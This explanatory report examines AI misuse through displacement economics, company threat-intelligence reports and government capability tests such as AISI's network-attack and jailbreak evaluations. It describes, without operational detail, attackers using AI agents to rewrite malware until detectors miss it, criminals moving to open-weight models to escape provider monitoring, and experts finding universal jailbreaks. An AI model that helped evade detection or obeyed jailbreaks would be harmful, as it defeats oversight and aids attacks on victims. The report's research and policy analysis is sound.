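*Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack trackers were available, while rates of other crimes barely changed. Since thieves could not tell which cars had trackers, every car became riskier to steal. In central cities, every three trackers prevented about one theft a year, according to a summary of the study from NBER, an American research organisation (*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, 1997).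 Thefts of cars with trackers were also three times as likely to lead to an arrest. In Los Angeles, the trackers helped to weaken the criminals by leading to the break-up of 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars for parts.

In high-crime areas, an additional tracker brought society benefits worth 15 times its cost. Buyers received less than 10% of the benefits. Almost all the rest went to other car owners, whose cars were now less likely to be stolen. Some insurers offered discounts on cars with trackers, but these were far too small to raise sales to the efficient level.

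From 2001, Ford installed the same tracker, LoJack, in selected new models in certain Mexican states. Its dealers advertised which models had it, so thieves could find out. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft rates before and after the installations began, allowing for local trends.

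The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars. This meant about 119 fewer thefts a year, but thieves stole about 22 more cars of the same models in states without the programme. Displacement therefore offset 18% of the reduction, leaving about 97 fewer thefts. Thefts of other models did not clearly increase, which suggests that many thieves wanted a specific model, probably for its parts.

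The two studies suggest that displacement depends on what attackers can see and how easily they can find a substitute. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) offers a theoretical model of displacement, in which a group divides its resources among several targets and a non-violent activity such as propaganda. When one target adds visible protection, the group moves some resources to the non-violent activity and some to other targets, which then face more risk.

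If protection is hidden, a terrorist group cannot pick out the weaker targets and can respond only to the general level of protection. When that level rises, the group attacks less, but only if it has a non-violent alternative that it values. Fewer attacks benefit everyone, including targets with no protection.

### How one airline's weak screening affects another

One organisation's protection can also lose value because another has neglected its own. An airline that screens all its own passengers' luggage may still load an unscreened bag from a connecting flight. Brookings' *Interdependent Security* gives the example of Pan Am flight 103, destroyed over Scotland in 1988 by a bomb in a bag first checked in with another airline.

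*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses how this affects incentives. In an invented example with two airlines, a bomb would cost either airline 1,000, and screening costs 90. An airline that does not screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb with its own passengers' luggage. If the other airline does not screen, there is also a 20% chance that a bomb will arrive in a transferred bag.

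If the other airline screens, an airline that also screens spends 90 to avoid an expected loss of 100, so screening is worthwhile. If the other does not, screening reduces the expected loss only from 280 to 200, because a transferred bomb might still destroy the aircraft. That saving of 80 is less than the cost. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to do so. They can end up both screening, at a cost of 90 each, or both not screening, with an expected loss of 280 each.

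Kunreuther and Heal found the same pattern for a wide range of costs and risks. When the parties are identical, either all of them invest or none do. In some situations, the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows.

In such a case, a government can get both firms to act by paying only part of one firm's costs. In the example, a subsidy of just over 10 would persuade one airline to screen even if the other did not. The other would then find screening worthwhile too, and the first would continue without the subsidy.

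AI providers are close to the weakest-link case when a criminal can get the same help from any of them. But an airline can lose its own aircraft because of another airline's carelessness, whereas an AI provider usually loses nothing when a rival fails to stop a scammer. The comparison fits better if one company's failure could damage the whole industry, for example if a disaster involving one model led lawmakers to restrict all models. For ordinary fraud, a small temporary subsidy is unlikely to set off lasting improvements across the industry.

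### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the price of terrorism insurance rose sharply, and the US government committed more than $250 billion over three years to back the market, much more than it committed for natural disasters. Lakdawalla and Zanjani argue that part of the reason for this difference is how people protect themselves when they cannot get affordable insurance.

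The owner of an uninsured office tower has a strong reason to add visible guards, which may push terrorists towards another building. The owner might also move the business out of the city centre, which could damage public morale if people saw it as giving in. The same argument hardly applies to most natural disasters, since protecting buildings in one town does not divert a hurricane to another.

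Subsidised insurance weakens the incentive to take such precautions, because an insured owner has less to lose. The subsidy can also reduce how much owners save on premiums by taking them. If guards lower a building's insurance premium by 100 and the government pays half of all premiums, the owner saves only 50.

Lakdawalla and Zanjani say that taxing the harmful precautions directly would be better, but officials would struggle to identify them. For example, a developer who avoids the city centre may fear terrorism or may lack the skill to build skyscrapers. The argument is a theoretical account of why governments intervene, and it does not show that legislators intended to reduce self-protection.

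The policy reverses when one party's protection makes others safer. The government should then encourage protection, and cheaper insurance would discourage it. Blocking by an AI provider often protects people outside the company, even though some misuse moves elsewhere. If taxpayers subsidised insurance against lawsuits over misuse, providers would have less reason to look for misuse. Insurers could offset this by requiring good monitoring as a condition of cover, but only if they could check that monitoring.

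### An illustration with 100 attempted frauds

A provider's enforcement figures can greatly overstate the benefit to society because of displacement, where blocked users move to another provider. Suppose scammers make 100 attempts to use a provider's model for fraud, and the provider blocks 60. The scammers take 45 of the blocked attempts to a rival, which fails to stop them, and abandon the other 15. The provider can truthfully report 60 blocked attempts, even though only 15 were prevented overall.

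This does not necessarily mean that the provider is doing too much. Suppose each successful attempt costs the provider whose model the scammers used 1 unit, in staff time and damage to its reputation, and costs the victims another 1. By blocking 60 attempts, the first provider saves 60, its rival loses 45 and the victims save 15, so society gains 30. The provider would be willing to spend up to 60, twice what society gains, which is the excessive guarding that Sandler's game predicts.

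If each attempt also costs the victims 10, blocking saves them 150 and the total gain rises to 165. The provider still gains only 60, so it will probably block too little. This is the likely result whenever the victims' loss is more than three times the provider's. A romance scam can cost a victim thousands of dollars and usually costs the provider very little, so too little blocking is the more likely problem in fraud, even with this much displacement.

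If the first provider tells its rival how to recognise the scammers, the rival might block 30 of the 45 displaced attempts. If the scammers then abandon those 30, society avoids 45 attempts instead of 15. The first provider has little private reason to send the warning, because attempts on its own system fall by 60 either way.

Open-weight models limit this gain. Suppose the scammers still make 20 of the 30 attempts using a model on their own computers, where no provider can block them. Society then avoids 25 attempts instead of 45. If the open-weight model is less capable and half of those 20 attempts fail, the total rises to 35. Pushing criminals towards a weaker model can be worthwhile, although providers can then no longer see what they are doing.

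Weakening the criminals does not have this limit. If a provider's analysis helped police arrest a gang responsible for 40 of the original 100 attempts, those 40 would stop, whichever models the gang used. The lasting benefit might be smaller, because other gangs could take over a profitable fraud.

The value of a warning also depends on what the recipient does with it. Sandler shows that countries can make matters worse by sharing intelligence without coordinating their defences. Once they know which target the terrorists prefer, each country becomes better at deflecting the attack towards somebody else. AI companies could similarly use one another's warnings to drive a gang from one service to another. Warning a bank that can freeze the gang's money may do more good, because money is harder to replace than a chatbot account.

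### Which results carry over to AI misuse

Sandler's definition of terrorism excludes acts done solely for profit, which is the motive for most fraud. A scam gang will probably abandon a method that is no longer profitable, so deterrence should work better against it than against people prepared to die for a cause. In this respect, scam gangs are more like car thieves than terrorists. Some hackers working for governments may be more like Lakdawalla and Zanjani's committed group, because they will continue even when an attack becomes expensive.

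The large number of attempts also makes AI misuse more like car theft than terrorism. The US State Department recorded between 125 and 665 international terrorist incidents a year from 1968 to 2001. Anthropic banned more than a million accounts in half a year, though not all for crime. With so many cases, researchers could measure displacement much as Gonzalez-Navarro did, by checking whether misuse rises at other providers after one provider improves its detection. They would need comparable records from several companies and would still miss people who had switched to running models privately.

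Criminals also learn from frequent attempts. A car thief who picks the wrong car may be arrested, but a scammer who triggers a provider's detection system may lose only an account and can try again with different wording. Repeated attempts can soon turn detection from a hidden precaution into a visible one, so it would be unwise to expect anything like LoJack's fifteenfold return from AI monitoring.

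Displacement is likely in AI misuse too, but its size is uncertain. Displacement cancelled less than a fifth of the benefit in Mexico and perhaps most of it for hijackings. Among AI misusers, it is probably greater for romance scammers, who can use almost any chatbot, than for advanced hackers.

The prediction that potential targets will guard themselves too much mostly fails for AI fraud, because the provider is seldom the victim. It may still hold for misuse that embarrasses a company more than it hurts anyone. For example, a provider might spend heavily to stop users from making its chatbot insult the company's chief executive, even if users could easily get the same insults from a rival's chatbot.

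The case that too little effort goes into weakening attackers is stronger for AI misuse than for terrorism. In Sandler's game, either country can strike alone. With AI misuse, the police usually need the provider's records of what a gang did, and the provider usually needs the police to arrest the gang's members. Extra money for the police alone would not solve the problem, because the provider would still bear much of the cost of preparing the evidence while outsiders got most of the benefit.

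Doing some of the work jointly may also save money. Sandler notes that nearly every EU country maintains its own commando force for hostage rescues, although a shared force would cost less per mission and gain more practice. AI companies would find it harder to merge their investigation teams, because each team works with its own customers' private records. They could more easily share translators, contacts with foreign police and specialists in tracing payments, all of which a small provider would struggle to afford alone.

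## What company reports on real misuse show and leave out

Much of what the public knows about criminals' use of AI comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all published reports in 2026, voluntarily and free of charge. The reports provide evidence about the crimes and also help test the economists' prediction that firms will publish too little.

### Where the cases come from

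In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out attacks with little human direction. The training company AI CERTs reports that Claude executed up to 90% of the tactical steps, and that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent confirmation. By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers working this way in every class it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

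Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of misuse: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, weapons development and the copying of AI models. The hacking cases alone involve at least six groups. A provider working from users' records sometimes has no evidence of a group's results except the group's own claims, as OpenAI found with "Date Bait". For example, hackers who broke into an energy company said they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

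OpenAI's February 2026 report, which describes "Date Bait", contains eight case studies: four on covert influence operations, three on scams and one on what it calls "virtual targeting". Investigators can sometimes check such cases against public material. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six X posts, each from a different account, that matched comments generated by one ChatGPT account. The match shows that someone posted the comments, but not that they persuaded anyone.

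Google can see more of an attack because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients. This lets Google see some attacks from the victim's side, including attacks that used a competitor's model. Google's Threat Intelligence Group published at least four reports on AI misuse in 2026. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's work, the group's own research, and misuse of Google's model, Gemini. The November edition covers both Gemini and other companies' tools.

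Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report starts from the attacks, drawing on signals from the company's security products and its dealings with a large network of customers and partners (Microsoft, 2026). The company can count break-ins and the routes attackers took.

### What the AI contributed

The most striking cases in Anthropic's report concern speed. One group, whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite the malware until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and its members intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

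Defenders used to slow a group like this by sharing ways to recognise its tools, which forced it to build new ones. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, rebuild faster than defenders can respond. If so, an explanation of how the group works stays useful for longer than a warning about one piece of software, which quickly loses its value.

Other cases concern scale. Anthropic linked several hackers to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of these hackers broke into a software supplier and took the data of about 200 of its business customers. The hacker also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

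AI also lets less experienced people attempt more. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. It ran AI agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security equipment, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, some of them showing people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer who was behind an attack from its sophistication.

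Google and Microsoft describe similar changes but put more emphasis on what has stayed the same. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief threat analyst said that attackers mostly still exploit known, unrepaired faults, only faster and in greater numbers. Google's September report found that people were still involved in attacks and still testing many of the AI techniques, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers likewise found attacks were faster and larger in scale but used no new methods. Adnkronos' *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina* (2026), which covers the same report, notes that the most sophisticated break-ins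 still need substantial human work.

The agreement carries some weight because the companies have different evidence. Anthropic sees what attackers ask for, while Google and Microsoft also see what happens to victims. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has come to a similar view. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency concluded that AI was industrialising attacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a weakness. ENISA also sees opportunities for better defence. It sells no security products, so its view is a useful check, although a less independent one if it relied on the companies' published findings.

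### What the companies pass on

Anthropic banned the accounts in each of its cases. For several cases, it also published technical details that other organisations can use to recognise the same attackers. In the ShinyHunters cases, it also contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. More generally, it says it shared intelligence "where appropriate", which leaves unclear how many warnings it sent, how quickly it sent them, and whether anybody acted on them.

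Google publishes its analysis openly but gives the technical details to registered users, according to iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*. In economic terms, the analysis is a public good and the details are closer to a club good, though a fairly open one if registration is easy. Google also disables the accounts involved and uses what it learns to improve Gemini's safeguards.

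Publication can also allow one company's findings to support another's. The suspected Russian group reached some of its targets through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft described this method in July 2026, and Anthropic later added how the group had used AI to run its operations. Readers could connect the two accounts without the companies joining a formal exchange, but only because both companies chose to publish and Anthropic pointed out the link.

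### Why cases do not measure misuse

Anthropic states that its case studies are not typical, and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. That choice is sensible for a report meant to warn people about new methods, but it means the cases cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

Larger samples have a similar weakness. Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The share could be lower among all hackers who use AI, because requests to write malicious software may be easier to detect than requests to translate an email or summarise a company's website.

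The number of accounts is also an unreliable guide to the number of people involved, because a gang may hold dozens of accounts or none. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI account. Such activity initially appears to come from the key's rightful owner in the provider's records.

Microsoft's figures, by contrast, count attacks without isolating AI's effect. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message, was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that generative AI probably explains part of the increase. That is plausible, but social engineering, a related category, fell from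 15% to 7% over the same period, so a change in how investigators sorted cases could also explain part of it. Phishing's share would also rise if other kinds of attack became less common.

Company reports on misuse do not show how much more harm AI allowed an attacker to do. Anthropic tries to judge this "uplift" by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It can see that a hacker emptied a database in hours, but not how long the same hacker would have taken without Claude or with a different model. Researchers would need a comparison group to answer that, but they can't recruit criminals for one.

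Cases from different companies' reports cannot simply be added together, because companies classify cases differently and use different names for the same group. OpenAI sorts its cases into types such as scams and influence operations, while Microsoft classifies break-ins by the route the attacker took. Anthropic calls one suspected Russian group GTG-20006, while public reporting links the same activity to a group called Midnight Blizzard. A total could therefore count one group several times and miss another that no company had chosen to describe.

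A simple misuse rate would require the number of misused accounts and the total number of accounts over the same period. A company that reports twice as many cases as its rival, without giving its total accounts, might have a worse problem, more customers or better investigators. A rise in cases could also be a good sign if it came from better detection.

### Misuse that moves to open-weight models

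Google has documented a case in which attackers used open-weight models to escape providers' monitoring. The Israeli news site ynet reported in September 2026 that a Chinese espionage group broke into organisations' cloud computing accounts and installed open models there, leaving the victims to pay for the computing.

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 AI-assisted operations in one year, 800 of them through monitored services, and providers detect and report half of those 800, or 400 cases. If there are 1,500 operations the next year but only 700 go through monitored services, providers that again detect half will report 350 cases. Reported cases will have fallen by an eighth while misuse has risen by half.

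Nobody has published good figures on how much misuse has moved to open-weight models, but there is evidence that criminals still want the leading closed models. One Russian-speaking group tried to get access to an unreleased version of Claude by attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but failed. Google found underground services that claimed to run their own models but secretly relied on commercial ones. Criminals would have little reason to steal access to Claude or Gemini if open-weight models met all their needs.

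Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are seven months behind closed ones at directing complex attacks, according to Help Net Security. Simple fraud seldom needs the strongest models, so it will probably move to open-weight models first. Reports from the providers of closed models would then lean further towards advanced hacking, and readers could mistake this for a change in crime itself.

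Open-weight models can also help investigators. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace* records an account of the attack given at a meeting by the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Safeguards on the leading closed models prevented Hugging Face's staff from using them to analyse the attack, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. Restricting open-weight models would therefore hinder defenders too, at least until providers can reliably recognise legitimate investigators.

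### The Paris Peace Forum's "evidence gap"

In July 2026, the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings governments and companies together on security questions, published a paper on these weaknesses. *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* argues that governments now know a good deal about what AI models can do in tests and much less about what attackers do with them. According to the paper, officials can assume that attackers use AI, but they lack evidence on how well it works, how much it adds to attackers' abilities and what harm results.

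The Forum says the gap exists partly because AI providers see the requests, while the companies that monitor networks or protect individual computers see the attacks. It adds that these three groups' records are in different formats and cover different periods, and that there is no agreed standard for marking an incident as AI-related.

Even with all three sets of records, an analyst might therefore be unable to tell whether AI had made a particular phishing message more convincing. The Forum expects combined evidence to be more useful for spotting trends than for settling individual cases. Interpol, the international police organisation, says similarly in its contribution to the paper that AI is often one part of a larger crime, which makes its effect hard to compare between countries.

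Companies and governments already need this missing evidence to decide who can use the strongest models. Pablo Rice, who heads the programme for the Forum, told the United Nations meeting that both had cited misuse to justify restricting access. If they overestimate the danger, defenders in poorer countries may lose useful tools for little gain in security.

The paper's own figures illustrate the problem it describes. It opens by asserting that misuse has reached an industrial scale, and supports this mainly with statistics from Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, KELA and IBM, which all sell security products or services, and from AISI.

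| Figure in the Forum's paper | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes from entry to data theft in the fastest break-ins | Palo Alto Networks, vendor | Speed, in a set of more than 750 serious incidents |
| 89% rise in AI-enabled operations in 2025 | CrowdStrike, vendor | Activity by more than 250 groups that it tracks |
| 200% rise in mentions of malicious AI tools, 2023 to 2024 | KELA, vendor | Discussion on underground platforms |
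| $4.4 million average cost of a data breach | IBM, vendor | Breaches in general, with or without AI |
| Length of hacking task that models can complete doubling about every four months | AISI, government | Models under test |
| 32-step attack completed in three of ten attempts | AISI, government | One model in a test network without defenders |

All four real-world figures come from security vendors, and both government figures come from tests. The vendors' figures may well be accurate, but their data come from attacked organisations that hire them, which leaves out those that can't afford to. Vendors also have an incentive to publish alarming figures because these help sell their services.

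The figures also vary in how well they support the claim about AI. Attackers may have become faster because of AI, better conventional tools or more practice, and the 72-minute figure does not distinguish between these causes. More talk about malicious AI tools could reflect curiosity or advertising as well as use. The Forum acknowledges that most estimates of the cost of attacks do not separate out AI's share. CrowdStrike's figure comes closest to measuring misuse, though an increase in recorded operations can partly reflect closer tracking.

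The Forum also has an interest in the conclusion, since it is recruiting partners for INTAiC, a project to fill the gap. INTAiC aims to produce shared assessments and eventually form a quick-response coalition of governments and businesses, according to CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats*. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) set out a second strand, on research funding, in another paper. But evidence from outside the Forum also supports the claim that no single organisation sees the whole. The dating-app studio described earlier used several companies' models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse is seldom limited to one platform.

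### The AI-Cyber Threat Index

INTAiC's main product is supposed to be an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index. The Paris Peace Forum promised to present the first one in Paris on 10–11 November 2026, but web and news searches in early December found no trace of it. The Forum may have missed its deadline, released the Index quietly, or given it only to participants. In any case, the Index has no known findings that could narrow the gap.

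In Paris that week, President Emmanuel Macron announced that about fifty leaders, company heads and experts had made commitments on AI risk, including better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, as The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security* reported. Such alerts could help with an attack on a hospital, but they would probably do little about thousands of small frauds that are each too minor to trigger one.

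The Index's design would limit it even if it appeared on time. The Forum plans to combine analyses that its partners already publish or choose to contribute, and each partner will keep control of its own data. This could produce common definitions and bring in evidence that the large companies rarely see, from hospitals, charities and local governments. But it could not correct for cases that partners never detected or decided to leave out. Google's threat group and Microsoft contributed to the July paper. The published list of contributors does not name OpenAI or Anthropic, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which took part.

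### Whose interests the reports serve

Companies supply some of this public good without payment. Anthropic published misuse reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, and OpenAI has been publishing them for more than two years. They do this even though the reports are poor advertising and help competitors. Anthropic says it hopes other developers will use its findings to recognise similar activity.

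Much of what the companies publish also serves their commercial interests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings alongside a security product that uses Gemini. Microsoft sells the kind of protection its report recommends.

The companies' attention to copying, which costs them money, is a clearer sign of self-interest. Anthropic treats unauthorised copying of its models as one of seven kinds of misuse, and named the Chinese competitors Moonshot and DeepSeek in its September report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Google reported in February that it had blocked more than 100,000 prompts intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning.

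Anthropic also reports that it found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one copying case, and says these models have extra safeguards against hacking. Customers and regulators have good reason to want this information, and it reflects well on Anthropic. The finding would be more convincing if outsiders knew how much misuse Anthropic's investigators normally fail to find.

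A report written for commercial reasons can still be accurate and useful. A bank can act on a good description of a scam whether the author wanted to help the public or sell software. The commercial motive is more visible in what companies leave out. They have reasons to publish a striking case that they stopped, but little reason to publish an estimate of the cases they missed. Some omissions are easier to justify, because privacy rules limit what a company can release and detailed detection rates could help criminals, but these omissions also leave the public without the information.

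Paying AI companies to write more case studies would be a poor use of public money, because they already write them. An independent audit would add more. If outside researchers examined a random sample of 10,000 accounts and found 20 misused accounts, 12 of which the provider had already caught, they could estimate that about 0.2% of accounts were misused and that the provider had missed about 40% of those. With only 20 cases, both estimates would be rough.

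Measuring rare crimes would need a different design. If hackers misused one account in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none of them. The researchers would have to sample suspicious accounts at a higher rate and then correct their estimates for it. They would also have to read private conversations, most of them innocent, so an audit would need strict limits on what the researchers could keep and whom they could tell.

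## What government-funded tests of AI models have found

Company reports describe misuse that has already happened, but government testers can start earlier, often before a model is released. They run capability tests, which are controlled trials of what a model can do, or help a person do, in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology.

No criminal takes part in a capability test, so it can warn of misuse but cannot detect any.

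Britain's AISI examined more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the methods it used. The cheapest are sets of questions that a computer marks. Others have a model write laboratory instructions or operate computers in a simulated network. The most expensive compare people who have AI help with people who do not.

### A simulated attack on a company network

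Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking abilities. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes results from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

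Each of these exercises tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack needs many skills in sequence. To test them together, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over fully. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

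A real company would usually be harder to attack. The simulated network had no staff or security software defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but could not say how it would fare against good defences. The model also failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial systems.

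These results were soon out of date. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. By late July, four closed models that the public could use had finished The Last Ones, the best in seven of ten attempts.

### How fast the length of hacking tasks is growing

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete alone. It estimates how long each hacking task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI compares the best models over time to calculate how quickly this length doubles.

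In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would manage tasks of almost three hours a year later at the first rate and almost six hours at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

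Part of the difficulty was that the tests had become too easy for the models. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. AISI had also timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

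Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The figure is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests models on software tasks. This makes it less likely that AISI's choice of tasks produced the trend. But AISI took its method from METR, so any flaw in the method would affect both figures.

### Whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory

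An AI model can attack a network by itself, but in a biology laboratory a person usually has to handle the cells and equipment. Testers therefore need to know whether AI makes an inexperienced person more capable. Measuring this requires a comparison group, which company reports lack.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest published trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The companies' safety filters were off.

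Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that could not produce anything dangerous, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. People with AI also tended to get further through each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI hindered people) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

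Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise in completion from about 19% to 40%, and so few people finished that it could easily have missed a smaller benefit from AI. The mid-2025 models it tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

This trial was privately funded by the Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum is an industry body for AI companies, so those companies helped to pay for evidence that anyone can read. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, so a sceptic might ask whether the board would have authorised an alarming result as readily. However, the researchers had publicly registered their plan before the work began, which would have made it harder to withhold the results unnoticed.

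The published trial from a government laboratory is much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a simpler task with bacteria to ten inexperienced employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

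AI's benefit to novices is clearer on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. AISI found that non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. It also reported that novices with AI had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, but its December 2025 report gave no figures for this.

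AISI also reported that the novices who used AI most were the most likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no such link in the cell-growing task. The link AISI found may only mean that determined people both ask more questions and work harder. A government that relied only on cheap computer-based tests would probably overestimate how much AI helps novices in the laboratory.

### How far Chinese open-weight models are behind

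The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Much of its published work concerns Chinese models, many of them open-weight. These tests are relevant to misuse because they help measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. That lag is roughly how long providers can monitor the use of a new ability before criminals can get it from an open-weight model.

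In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined, on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

The size of the gap varied by subject. On difficult science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. On CAISI's hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 32%, which CAISI estimated from part of the test.

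CAISI, a US government body, took some precautions against favouring American models. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

The gap between open-weight and closed models may be shorter for hacking alone. In July, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

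The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

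Kimi K3 was further from the frontier than that single success suggests. It completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

### Weaknesses in companies' safeguards

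AISI also tests how easily someone can get around a model's safeguards. By December 2025 it had found "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Some systems were becoming harder to jailbreak. For requests about biological weapons, AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI found much less improvement for other kinds of misuse and for open-weight models.

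Seven hours of expert work would deter many people, but one person who finds a working jailbreak can sell or publish it. Others can then use it without doing that work, until the provider blocks it.

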